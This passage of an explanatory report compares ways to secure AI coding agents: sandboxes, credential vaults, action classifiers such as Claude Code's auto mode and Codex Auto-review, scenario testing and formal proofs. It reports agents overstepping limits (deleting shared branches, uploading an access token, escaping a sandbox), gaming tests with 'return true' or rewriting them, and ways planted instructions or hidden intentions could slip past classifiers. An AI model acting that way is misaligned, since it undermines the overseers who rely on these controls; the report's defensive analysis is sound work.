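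A numerical cap is therefore much better at stopping spam than at stopping leaks, because a single comment is enough to publish a password. GitHub accepts the related risk that an agent will write something plausible but inappropriate within its limits, and suggests monitoring and periodic review. The firewall, proxy and gateway records would help the shop work out what had happened and replace the key, but only after the leak.

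If the workflow allowed a pull request instead of a comment, the attacker might ask the agent to add a flaw to the reset page. Staged writes would send that change to the shop's reviewers and tests but would do little to help them detect the flaw.

All of this also depends on the shop writing its workflow carefully. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that the protections don't cover write permissions an author grants directly or custom jobs an author adds. The people who edit workflow files are therefore an important part of the defence. In a factory like Tessl's, where agents propose changes to the factory itself, a company would also need to ensure that no agent can loosen its own limits without a person's approval.

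### Agyn

GitHub's product mainly protects code repositories. *Agyn* (Benkovich and Valkov, May 2026), an open-source platform, applies similar ideas to agents that need a company's internal databases and services. It is built on Kubernetes, a common system for running containers across many machines. One agent definition can produce many short-lived copies, each serving one user and one task.

Companies define these agents in Terraform, a tool that sets up computing infrastructure from configuration files. The files cover the agent's MCP servers, storage and network identity, as well as the usual contents of an agent definition. A company can package a combination that works, such as a mail server and its key, for other teams to reuse.

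Agyn gives each secret only to the container that needs it. The agent definition for the reset page in the previous section gave the coding agent a test key for the mail service. In Agyn, that key would normally go to the mail MCP server's container, and the agent would ask that server to send a message. The containers have separate files and processes, so neither a misled agent nor a compromised MCP server in another container could read the key. An attacker who misled the agent could still get it to send messages through the mail server.

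Many company networks trust anything already inside them. Agyn instead issues a certificate to each copy of an agent when it starts, and services use the certificate to identify that copy as soon as it connects. Services pass this identity along with each request, so a database several steps away can still identify which agent made the request. Policies list the services each agent can reach, and the network blocks everything else. Separate permissions control which people can configure an agent or take part in its conversations.

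By default, the platform shuts down an agent after five idle minutes and deletes its network identity. It keeps the agent's storage so that the next copy can continue the work, but this means a harmful file from one session could still be there in the next.

Benkovich and Valkov compare Agyn with four other platforms, from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and the open-source project kagent. Only Agyn has all seven features they list, including credential isolation and access denied by default. But Benkovich and Valkov built Agyn and chose the features. They also use the same mark for partial support and for "unknown", so some of the other platforms' apparent gaps may not be real.

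They also conclude that even a compromised model can't leak credentials or reach unauthorised services. That follows from the design if every part works and the company has configured it correctly, but they report no attacks against the running system. They acknowledge that Agyn still lacks a firm spending cap and that its permission system doesn't yet cover everything.

### Terok

Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, argue that confinement lets developers give agents more freedom. An agent is useful largely because it can work through errors without asking. Having to approve each command would take that advantage away, and they expect most developers to eventually give up and allow everything. Vyskočil and colleagues also distrust lists of forbidden commands, since agents find other ways to get the same result.

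Their proof of concept, published in August 2026, lets the agent act freely inside a container. At first they thought the container would be enough, but they soon added a vault for credentials, a gateway for code and a firewall that blocks all outside connections by default.

Like GitHub's API proxy, the vault addresses a problem that Vyskočil and colleagues describe as hiding a key from the software that has to use it. The vault keeps the real keys outside the container and inserts them into the agent's requests on the way out. In March 2026, attackers who compromised LiteLLM, a package that connects programs to language models, tried to steal such keys.

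The code gateway is a local copy of the project that stands between the agent and the real repository. The agent can save, branch and merge there freely. A person then reviews the result and forwards the parts worth keeping. This is a staged write on a larger scale, since the person judges finished work instead of dozens of small steps.

Vyskočil and colleagues admit that this check is "certainly not trivial", especially if the agent has deliberately hidden something. It would also be hard to sustain at the pace of a team like Copilot Cowork's.

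The firewall brings back some of the interruptions that the design is meant to avoid. When the agent tries to contact a new address, the developer can get a desktop notification and must choose whether to allow the connection. These notifications should be far less frequent than requests to run commands would be, but a developer in a hurry could approve them just as carelessly.

Terok isn't designed to protect against an escape from the container, a compromised host computer or a dishonest model provider. Vyskočil and colleagues explain how each safeguard should counter each risk but don't measure how well the safeguards work.

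### What different sandboxes share with the host

Terok normally uses containers, with small virtual machines as an experimental option. The choice affects what an attacker would have to break to reach the host, the computer on which the sandbox runs. The most important difference is that programs in a container use the host's kernel, while those in a virtual machine use a separate one. The kernel controls files, memory and devices, so a program that takes over the host's kernel can usually reach everything else on the host.

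The lightest sandboxes are rules that the host's kernel applies to an ordinary program. Linux has Landlock for this, and Macs have Seatbelt. Nono, an open-source tool, uses both, and the limits it sets stay in force as long as the program runs. Prasakis notes that the sandboxes built into Claude Code and Codex are also among the lighter kinds, which don't give the agent its own kernel.

A container also uses the host's kernel. Some products put a user-space kernel between the agent and the host's kernel, a program that handles most of the agent's requests itself. A microVM, or small virtual machine, runs its own stripped-down kernel, so an attacker who took over that kernel would still have to break out of the virtual machine. The table draws partly on Pillar Security's *your ai agent will run untrusted code now what*, an overview by a security vendor.

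| Kind of sandbox | What it shares with the host | Cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules (Landlock, Seatbelt) | The kernel, plus any files and programs the rules allow | No separate system to start, but mainly for local use | Flaws in the kernel and gaps in the rules |
| Container | The kernel | About 90 milliseconds to start in one product | Flaws in the kernel |
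| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The kernel, but mostly through an intermediate program | The intermediate program has to handle requests correctly | Flaws in the intermediate program |
| MicroVM | The hardware, through software that manages the virtual machine | About 150 milliseconds to start in one product, and more work to operate | Flaws in the managing software |

A difference of 60 milliseconds hardly matters to an agent that works for several minutes. The main drawbacks of microVMs are the effort of running them and the limits on session length that Pillar Security mentions. That effort seems easy to justify for a factory that runs code nobody has read.

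However, choosing a microVM doesn't guarantee better protection, even though microVMs did clearly better in one test. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) measured five products with their default settings on a Linux server. The test ran the same Python job in each and counted the different kinds of request that reached the host's kernel. The three microVM products made 8, 13 and 25 kinds, while gVisor made 41 and the container product, Daytona, made 62.

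Another test reversed part of this order. Andronchik and Lokhmakov listed 14 kernel features that past attacks had exploited and checked which ones code in the sandbox could reach. It could reach 5 in gVisor, 7 in E2B, 11 in both Daytona and Microsandbox, and 12 in Arrakis. E2B, Microsandbox and Arrakis all use microVMs. Code that can reach a feature may not be able to exploit it, and in a microVM an attacker might gain control only of the small inner kernel. Still, the default settings matter as well as the type of sandbox.

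Isolation also depends on prompt updates. The projects behind the underlying isolation software usually had a fix ready on the day a flaw became public. Products built on that software took from 0 to more than 471 days to adopt the fix, and for some of them outsiders couldn't tell how long it took. A company that runs an old version of a strong design may be worse off than one with an up-to-date container. Andronchik and Lokhmakov deliberately give no overall ranking, and they studied companies that run agents on their own machines. A factory that puts several customers' agents on one machine would need other evidence.

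The kind of sandbox also affects only one of the two boundaries that Prasakis describes, the boundary with the host, which protects the developer's computer. The boundary with the network protects the data inside the sandbox, and other people's systems, from the agent. A microVM with open internet access could keep the laptop safe while the agent uploads all the code it was given. Both boundaries can also fail together, as they did when an OpenAI agent used a chain of flaws to get out of its sandbox and onto the internet.

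Builders also have to decide which parts of an agent to put inside the sandbox. *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents tools that run every command from Claude Code, Codex or Pi in a separate Linux sandbox, which can reach only the folders and addresses the user allows. The sandbox doesn't need the key used to call the model, so it should be easier to keep that key away from the commands. The harness stays outside, though, so a flaw in the harness could expose the host.

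A sandbox doesn't make up for generous permissions. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026) notes that an agent in a container or microVM still holds every key its owner gave it. Nono has started to address this by giving each tool call its own narrow authority, so access granted for one step doesn't last for the whole session. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* tested four sandboxes, two of them its own, against six types of attack. None blocked every attack, but all were better than no sandbox.

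Many developers seem to run coding agents without a sandbox. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, of whom 68 used coding agents, and fewer than 40 percent of those users ran them in a sandbox. The exact share means little because Prasakis recruited respondents informally, through professional contacts, a start-up community and a university course. Respondents' complaints that sandboxes were hard to set up and share files with are more informative. They suggest that some people go without a sandbox because it is inconvenient, even if they accept the case for confinement.

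## The case for screening each action

A useful agent needs some access that could do harm. The agent building the shop's password-reset page has to save code to a repository, install packages and perhaps test a change to the customer database. Confinement can remove access the agent doesn't need, but it can't distinguish good uses of the remaining access from bad ones. People who favour screening want something to judge each action in context, just before it happens.

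Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points out that a push, the command that sends saved code to a shared repository, can be routine or a leak, depending on where the code lands. If a company has both a private and a public repository on GitHub, a firewall that allows GitHub will allow a push to either one. Whether other commands are acceptable depends on what the user wanted. For example, a force push overwrites the shared history of a branch. In an example from Anthropic, a request to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, but "force-push this branch" does.

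Context matters just as much when an agent oversteps with no attacker involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes an internal log of cases where agents took more initiative than the user intended. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a shared repository, and in another, an agent uploaded an engineer's access token to a company computing cluster.

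Some supporters of screening want people to make the important decisions, while others would give most of them to an action classifier, a second model that allows or blocks each action the agent proposes. Many products let customers combine the two.

### People at the decision points

The simplest design is the permission prompt. In Claude Code's manual mode, the harness asks for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. The user may know things that aren't in the code, for example that the shop's accountants still rely on a database table labelled "old".

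Approval prompts only help if people read them, and they appear very often. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve about 97 percent of them. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts switched off. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found similar habits inside OpenAI, where a sizable minority of users allowed every command that begins with the word "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

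A user who approves a plan makes one larger decision instead of many small ones. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can explore the code but normally can't edit it until the user accepts its plan. Users reject 39 percent of plans and only 3 percent of permission requests, which suggests that they think harder about plans. They may also reject a plan because they want something different, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how well they spot danger. Once the user accepts, the agent can start editing, and the user chooses whether to approve each edit or let the agent continue in auto mode. When accepting the plan, the user can't anticipate a planted instruction that the agent reads an hour later.

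A company can also require a person's approval for a few actions and let everything else run. In Claude Code, a team can do this with "ask" rules, for example by requiring approval before every push. An ask rule matches the beginning of a command, so it can miss the same push written another way. For teams that need a firmer check, Anthropic suggests a script that inspects the full command. According to release notes from Anthropic (2026), mods, which are add-ons that change how Claude Code behaves, have also been able to make their own tool calls without triggering a user's ask rules since 9 November. Rules that forbid an action outright still apply to mods.

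IBM's Bob, released worldwide in April 2026, lets developers choose where it stops for approval, with settings that range from manual to automatic by type of task. IBM (2026) describes role-based agents that work from planning through to operations. IBM presents the approval settings as keeping humans in the loop, but a developer who approves most task types automatically will see very little of what the agents do. Bob also scans for sensitive data, enforces policies as it works and records what its command-line agents do, so a company could at least trace an action that nobody approved.

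How often people should step in may depend on whom a mistake would affect. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who lets the classifier handle approvals for all coding work. When Claude Code reviews another person's pull request, the engineer switches back to manual mode and reads each review before it goes out.

### How auto mode reaches a decision

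Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's permission prompts with automatic checks. The agent building the reset page might open a complaint containing a planted request to send the customer list to an outside address.

The complaint first goes through a probe, a detector on Anthropic's servers that scans files, web pages and other tool results before the agent reads them. If the text looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the probe adds a warning to distrust the text and keep to the user's request. The agent still receives the complaint and could obey it.

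If it does obey, it will propose a command that sends the list. Claude Code then runs a series of checks in a fixed order, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes. The user's and company's rules come first, so a rule that blocks the command or requires the user's approval normally takes effect at once. Saved approvals also count, but auto mode ignores very broad ones because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

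Claude Code next allows most file reading, and it allows edits inside the project folder except to protected files, including its own settings. People can inspect and undo those edits later through version control, but at this point the agent could write a security flaw into the reset page without any check.

The classifier examines the remaining actions, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools. In the first stage, a model gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first stage blocks an action, a second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. This keeps costs down because the slower reasoning runs only on blocked actions. But the second stage can only release blocked actions, so it can't catch any that the first stage wrongly allowed.

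The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's CLAUDE.md instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, where planted instructions usually arrive. In the shop's case, its input leaves out the complaint but shows that the user asked for a reset page and that the agent is about to send customer data to a stranger. That should be enough for it to block the command.

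Because the classifier doesn't receive tool results, it can't determine whether an agent that proposes to delete a test account called "demo-7" found that name in a list or made it up. Anthropic tested other arrangements before choosing this one. Adding the agent's explanations and the tool results made the classifier worse at recognising overeager actions. With only tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic has since added a few facts to the classifier's input, such as whether a push would go to a public repository and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

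CLAUDE.md is the one file from the repository that the classifier routinely reads. A team can write "never force-push" there once to guide both the agent and the classifier, but someone who tampered with the file might also influence both. Anthropic guards against a related problem, a hostile repository supplying its own exceptions, by ignoring any classifier settings stored in the project.

The classifier's rules are written in ordinary English, and Anthropic divides its prohibitions into soft and hard rules. Soft rules cover actions such as force pushes and releases to a live site, and an exception or a specific request from the user can override them. A hard rule blocks the action whatever the user has asked for. The default hard rule covers sending private code or secrets to an outside destination, and a user who wants to do that must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Companies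 can add more hard rules. In every mode, Anthropic also prevents Claude Code from automatically approving certain actions, such as using an outside service that the organisation has set to require approval.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a refusal and tries to find a safer way to continue. If it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the next action.

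An unattended run usually has no person to prompt. In the March design, repeated blocks ended such a run. According to Anthropic's later documentation, the agent instead keeps working without the blocked action. This helps a long job finish, but a factory running overnight has no developer at the keyboard to step in.

When a lead agent gives a task to a subagent, the subagent receives the instruction as if a user had written it, so even a task that no user wanted would look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task before the subagent starts, each action the subagent takes, and its whole history when it reports back. If that last check finds a problem, the lead agent still gets the results, with a warning attached.

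### Codex and GitHub check at other points

OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April 2026. Codex can do whatever its sandbox permits without review. To go further, for example to contact a blocked address or edit a file elsewhere on the computer, it must request approval, and a separate Codex agent answers in place of the user. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 ran within the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the refused actions and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

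The reviewer gets more information than Claude Code's classifier. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. It could probably work out where "demo-7" came from, but it may also read the planted complaint.

When Auto-review refuses an action, it sends the agent the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same result another way. The user can approve one refused action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again.

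GitHub Agentic Workflows applies threat detection once per run, to the writes the agent has staged by the time it finishes. A model checks these writes, along with the workflow's instructions, for signs of prompt injection, a leaked secret or malicious code. If it finds any of these, or if the check fails, GitHub applies none of the changes. This check can consider a whole code change at once, whereas auto mode and Auto-review mostly judge single steps. It can't stop anything during the run, so GitHub relies on confinement for that.

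| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex Auto-review | GitHub's threat detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it checks | Before most commands and outside requests | When the agent asks to go beyond its sandbox | After the agent finishes, before changes take effect |
| What the checker sees | The user's messages, project instructions and most of the agent's actions | The user's messages, the agent's actions and updates, and relevant tool results | The workflow's instructions and the proposed text and code |
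| After a block | The agent tries another way | The agent gets the reason and tries another way | The workflow fails |
| After repeated blocks | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews | Does not apply |

### False alarms and misses

Every screening system makes two kinds of mistakes: false alarms, when it blocks a harmless action, and misses, when it lets a harmful one through. A classifier that blocks anything slightly suspicious has fewer misses but more false alarms. Making it more lenient has the opposite effect.

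False alarms can outnumber real catches because harmful actions are rare. Suppose a factory's agents take 10,000 actions in a day and 10 of them are harmful. A strict classifier might miss only one of the 10 but also block 5 percent of the harmless actions, causing about 500 false alarms. Making the classifier more lenient might reduce the false alarms to 50 but let three harmful actions through. The better choice depends on how much damage two more harmful actions could do and how people would react to 450 more interruptions.

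People may respond to false alarms by turning the system off. OpenAI let a model that reviews its code miss somewhat more problems, on the grounds that users bypass a defence that raises too many false alarms. Auto mode instead tries to make false alarms less disruptive. A wrongly blocked agent usually tries another approach and carries on, so the user may never notice. Auto mode's second stage clears most of the first stage's false alarms but also lets through some harmful actions that the first stage caught, so the system still has to trade false alarms against misses.

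A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake. Trębacz and colleagues found that more capable models were better at recognising risks and what the user wanted. More context can also help. If the classifier's input shows that a repository is private, the classifier can allow a routine push there and still block the same push to a public one. The company can also send the classifier fewer doubtful cases. OpenAI advises users whose harmless actions often need review to adjust the sandbox rather than teach the reviewer to approve them.

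### A model guarding a model

An action classifier is itself a language model, so it has the same weakness to planted instructions that David C describes, and whatever fools the agent might also fool the classifier. The two may also miss the same problems, especially if the same company trained both.

Supporters reply that the guard has a different job from the agent and sees different information. Trębacz and colleagues argue that an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat a security boundary as an obstacle, whereas the guard only has to decide whether one action should run. Anthropic adds that an attacker faces two defences in auto mode. The planted text must get past the probe, then lead the agent to attempt an action that looks safe and requested to a classifier that has never seen the text.

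This reply works best for auto mode, because its classifier doesn't read tool results. It is weaker for Auto-review, whose reviewer may read hostile ones. GitHub's detector reads the agent's output and by default runs on the same AI engine as the agent. A company can choose another engine or add conventional scanning tools.

Hiding the planted text also does not prevent poor judgement. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take "clean up the PR" (pull request) as permission for a force push. The agent had presumably made the same mistake.

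Supporters also argue that screening should be compared with what people do now, which is often to approve actions without reading them or to turn the prompts off. Anthropic reports that auto mode did much better than paid testers at stopping dangerous commands. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI presents its classifier as a guarantee, however. OpenAI's testers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system ever to offer certainty. They also warn that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look ordinary, or do the harm inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check actions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

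For its own work, OpenAI combines the Auto-review classifier with fixed limits. It requires Codex to stay in a sandbox and uses a network policy that allows expected addresses, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The classifier handles only the cases these limits leave open.

### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a preview for Team plan customers. Anthropic opened it to all users on 10 July and made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August. Enterprise customers and people using Claude through the API or a cloud provider could choose auto mode, but their sessions still started in manual mode.

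That exception lasted about six weeks. On 28 September Anthropic made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, on every plan and provider. A day later it extended the default to unattended sessions that use a third-party provider or have telemetry (usage reporting) switched off. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans would follow the next week.

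Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, objects that the new default may have loosened teams' safeguards without anyone approving the change. The complaint is fair for a team that read its prompts carefully but had never chosen a mode. Anthropic acknowledged in March that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks every action. Teams that had explicitly chosen manual mode keep it.

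People who had switched off all checks have the most to gain from screening. But if they had saved that choice as their own default, a new default doesn't replace it unless they accept a one-time offer to change.

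## The case for judging the finished software

People who hold the third view start from the software's users. If the web shop's password-reset page sends each link to the right person and rejects expired ones, it doesn't matter to a customer whether the author was an engineer or a model that had just read a planted instruction. Supporters would therefore focus on checking what the software does, and make the checks strong enough that nobody has to trust the author.

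Planted instructions, hostile packages and honest mistakes all reach users through the behaviour of the finished program, so one set of checks on that behaviour could in principle cover all three. Confinement and screening do little about flaws in code that the agent is allowed to write. Unlike human reviewers, automatic checks can also keep pace with agents. And developers already accept some code they never read, such as the machine code a compiler produces from their programs.

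### StrongDM's two rules

The best-known attempt to work this way comes from StrongDM, a company whose software controls access to a business's servers and other systems. On 6 February, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) set out the team's two rules, that people must not write code and must not review it. McCarthy, then the company's chief technology officer, had started the three-person team in July 2025.

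McCarthy traces the idea to late 2024. Before then, when an agent worked on a program for a long time, its small errors accumulated until the program broke. With a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5, long runs began to improve the program instead.

StrongDM's *Techniques* compares code to the weights of a trained model, the huge set of numbers that determines its output. Nobody judges a model by reading its weights, and StrongDM likewise judges whether code is correct only by how it behaves. People still decide what to build and correct the factory when it goes wrong. StrongDM's *The Principles* describes the rest as a loop. Agents start from a "seed", which can be a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing codebase. They build the software, test it in conditions as close to real use as possible, and feed the results back until it passes and keeps passing.

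### From tests to scenarios

The team's first attempts without hand-written code didn't get far, so it added tests, but the agents soon found shortcuts. Suppose one of the shop's tests checks that the reset page accepts a valid link. An agent can pass that test with one line, `return true`, which accepts every link, including expired ones. If the tests are in the codebase, an agent can also rewrite them to match whatever the code does.

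McCarthy also complained that tests are too rigid. Much of StrongDM's software contains language models, which may word a correct answer differently each time. A test that expects one exact answer would reject many correct ones.

The team replaced tests with scenarios, which describe from end to end what a user should be able to do. It often stores them outside the codebase. A scenario for the password reset page might read: "A customer forgets her password, asks for a link, opens it within the hour and chooses a new password. She can then log in with the new password but not the old one." A simulated customer tries this on the running software, and a language model judges from the record whether a real customer would have been satisfied.

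Machine-learning researchers similarly hold back part of their data to test a model on examples it hasn't seen. *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* (Willison, 2026) compares the scenarios to an outside testing team, which is expensive but effective.

Hiding the scenarios prevents an agent from editing them, but the loop runs until they pass, so the agents still learn something about them from every failure. After enough rounds, the agents may have fitted the software to those particular scenarios, as a student can learn the answers to a practice exam by retaking it. A careful team would keep a second set and use it only once, for the final decision.

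Because the outcome can vary from run to run, StrongDM measures success as a fraction, which it calls satisfaction:

```
satisfaction = runs that probably satisfied the user
               -------------------------------------
                        all observed runs
```

### Copies of outside services

A fraction like this means little unless it comes from many runs, which are difficult to do on live services. StrongDM was building software to manage permissions across services such as Slack and Okta, which handles company logins. Thousands of simulated employees asking for access would soon hit the services' usage limits or look like abuse.

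StrongDM's agents therefore built working copies of Okta, Jira, Slack, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets, which the company calls digital twins. Willison visited the team in October 2025 and saw demonstrations of the copies and a swarm of simulated test agents running through scenarios. As Willison understood it, the team gave an agent a service's public documentation and had it write a program that responded as the service would. Jay Taylor, who created the copies, later said they had to work with the software libraries developers commonly use to connect to the real services.

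StrongDM also checks each copy against the live service until it finds no more differences, according to its *Digital Twin Universe*. The copies let the company run thousands of scenarios an hour, repeat any run under identical conditions, and cause failures that would be dangerous on a live service. They probably also confine agents somewhat, since an agent that misbehaves in a copy of Slack doesn't send messages to anyone.

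However, an error in a copy affects every run that uses it. If the shop's copy of its mail service delivers messages instantly but the real one sometimes takes over an hour, the reset page could pass every scenario and still send some customers links that expire before they arrive. Live services also change, so someone has to keep comparing the copies with them.

### A high score with a serious flaw

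Suppose the shop writes 40 scenarios for its reset page and runs each one 250 times, for 10,000 runs in all. The judging model finds that 9,900 would have satisfied the customer, so satisfaction is 99 percent. In the other 100, the customer gave up after a confusing error message.

Now suppose the page has a flaw that appears once in every 50,000 requests. When two customers ask for links at almost the same moment, one of them may receive a link to the other's account. The chance that 10,000 runs never trigger the flaw is (1 − 1/50,000)^10,000, or about 82 percent. If one run did trigger it, satisfaction would drop only from 99 percent to 98.99, a hundredth of the drop the confusing message would cause.

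At 5,000 runs an hour, the shop could do 120,000 in a day, which would lower the chance of missing the flaw to about 9 percent. But this works only if the simulated customers sometimes make requests at the same moment, as real ones do, because the flaw never appears when they take turns.

Even a perfect test record doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If 10,000 independent runs produce no failures of a certain kind, a standard rule of thumb gives 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. A shop that handles 200,000 resets a year could still have up to 60 such failures.

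These calculations also depend on the page's users behaving like the simulated customers. An attacker looks for the rare condition and creates it on purpose, so someone who knows about a flaw that affects one ordinary request in 50,000 might be able to trigger it nearly every time.

The shop could improve its check by adding scenarios with a hostile user. StrongDM lists "adversarial use" among the things a factory can learn from. The shop could also reject any version that ever opened the wrong account, whatever its average score.

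Neither change would help against a malicious customer. Someone who orders a fake bank page will be satisfied if it is convincing, and has no reason to write scenarios that protect the people who type their passwords into it.

### Proof instead of sampling

A stricter form of the same view replaces sampled runs with a mathematical proof. In formal verification, someone writes a formal specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and then proves that the code meets it for every possible input. For the reset page, part of the specification might say:

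```
For every link L, account A and time t:
if L can change A's password at time t, then
  - the shop issued L for account A,
  - nobody has used L before, and
  - t is no more than one hour after the shop issued L.
```

People write such proofs with a proof assistant like Lean or Coq (now called Rocq). Its kernel, a small program, checks each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow. The check doesn't depend on the author's honesty or skill, so agents can try any number of approaches.

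A proof of the statement above would rule out the one-in-50,000 flaw if the formal description of the page allows for two requests at once. But a page that rejected every link would also meet this specification, so the shop would need a second statement, that a valid link works. Neither statement rules out a page that reveals which email addresses have accounts, or protects a customer whose email a thief can read. The proof shows only that the code matches the specification, so somebody still has to judge whether the specification describes a safe page.

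A real example has the same limits. An AI system converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from the programming language C to Lean, passed zlib's test suite and proved a theorem about the result. Lean (2026) gives the theorem, which in simplified form says:

```
For all data, compression levels and size limits:
if size(data) <= limit, then
decompress(compress(data, level), limit) = data
```

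The theorem guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any file within the limit loses no data, which no number of tests could establish for every file. But two functions that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, so the evidence that the new library compresses anything comes from the tests. The theorem also doesn't cover what happens when the decompressor receives a damaged or hostile file that the compressor didn't make.

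kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the verified zlib by running it on automatically generated inputs. In 105 million runs, the application code had no memory errors, which is impressive because such errors are a common source of attacks on this kind of software. The runs did expose two bugs outside the proofs. One, in a part with no specification, could make the program unavailable. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that a Lean program needs in order to run.

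The kernel can also have flaws. Lean's release notes for 22 July 2026 describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Hostile code could make the kernel accept a false theorem, but only if it ran in the same process as the kernel. The flaw didn't affect Lean's recommended method for checking proofs from untrusted authors. Six days later, Lean fixed another flaw that affected this method too. A second, independently written checker didn't have that flaw, but it had a different bug, and Ramana Kumar, who discovered the flaw in Lean, showed that a single proof could exploit both.

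An honest agent is very unlikely to stumble on such a flaw, but a misled one might be told to use it. A factory that relies on proofs should therefore keep its checkers up to date and run them where the agents can't interfere.

### What agents have proved about real software

Companies used formal verification before agents could write proofs, mostly where an error would have serious consequences. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) notes that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who may do what. Few other companies could afford the expert labour. AI systems were also doing well with Lean in mathematics. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proved theorems in Lean at the level of a silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and *Nature* published the work in 2025.

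By 2026 general coding agents were proving theorems about software. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan and Kan (2026) gave an agent whole lemmas, the intermediate statements that make up a large proof, and let it choose its own approach. It proved every lemma without help from a Coq expert, including all 318 in the reglang project, where earlier provers based on language models had managed barely one in eight. The agent received the statements to prove, so the results don't show whether it could have chosen the right ones.

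*Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) describes a system in which a user states a requirement in ordinary language, and a coding agent and a proving agent together produce the code, the formal specification and the proof. In a case study, the agents built an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions written in another language. A model then wrote 265 tests covering all 47 of its instructions, and the interpreter passed them all. This approach removes a lot of expert work, but it also lets the agents write the specification that their own code is checked against. If they misunderstand the user, the specification will be wrong, and the kernel will still confirm that the code meets it.

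Size is the other obstacle. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) points to a C compiler that Anthropic built with parallel agents in two weeks for under $20,000. It has 100,000 lines and can compile Linux, but as of February nobody had proved it correct. De Moura is Lean's chief architect and has an interest in its wider use. In *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem*, Marron (2026) adds that a full formal specification is often as long and complex as the code itself. Reading all of it would then save little effort over reading the code.

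The zlib theorem suggests that it is more practical to prove a few short statements about the properties that matter most and test the rest. For the shop, it might be worth proving that no link ever opens the wrong account. The page's ease of use can't be proved, because nobody can define it exactly.

### When the same technology writes and judges the code

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that StrongDM's check is circular because language models both write the code and decide whether it works. A human tester is useful largely because they make different assumptions from the author, whereas two models may miss the same problems. If neither the coding agent nor the judge accounts for two customers asking for links at once, more runs won't reveal the problem.

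The article also cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people target it. The agents aim for a high satisfaction score, which isn't quite the same as serving users, and later versions of the `return true` trick may be harder to spot.

StrongDM's methods address part of this circularity. People shape the scenarios, the coding agents can't rewrite them, and the team compares its copies of services with the real ones, whose behaviour doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Many outcomes also need very little judgement to check. For example, software can test whether the old password still works without using a model. Formal verification goes further, since a proof kernel isn't a language model and there is no reason to expect it to have the same blind spots, though the circularity returns if models also write the specification.

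A factory can also use different models for different jobs. In June, StrongDM's *Weather Report* (2026), a public log of the models its team uses, listed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the recommended default for everyday work and as the model for quality assurance and security review. By 28 September, the team had moved quality assurance to a newer OpenAI model and security review to Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The log doesn't describe this as a safeguard, but it should make shared mistakes less common, though models from different companies can still make the same ones. A security review presumably involves a model reading the code, so StrongDM's code may be less opaque than its comparison with model weights suggests.

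The article's legal objections are harder to answer with better engineering. If unreviewed software fails and a customer loses data, it is unclear whether the engineers who designed the factory, the model's provider or the company that sold the product should be liable. A vendor can truthfully tell customers that its satisfaction score was high, but no industry standard defines a sufficient score, and auditors have no accepted way to check one. Contracts still contain the disclaimers that companies wrote for code made by people. Stanford Law School suggests that a confident vendor could instead offer a warranty based on its scores, its scenarios and the accuracy of its service copies, but knows of none that has.

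### Whether people must read the code

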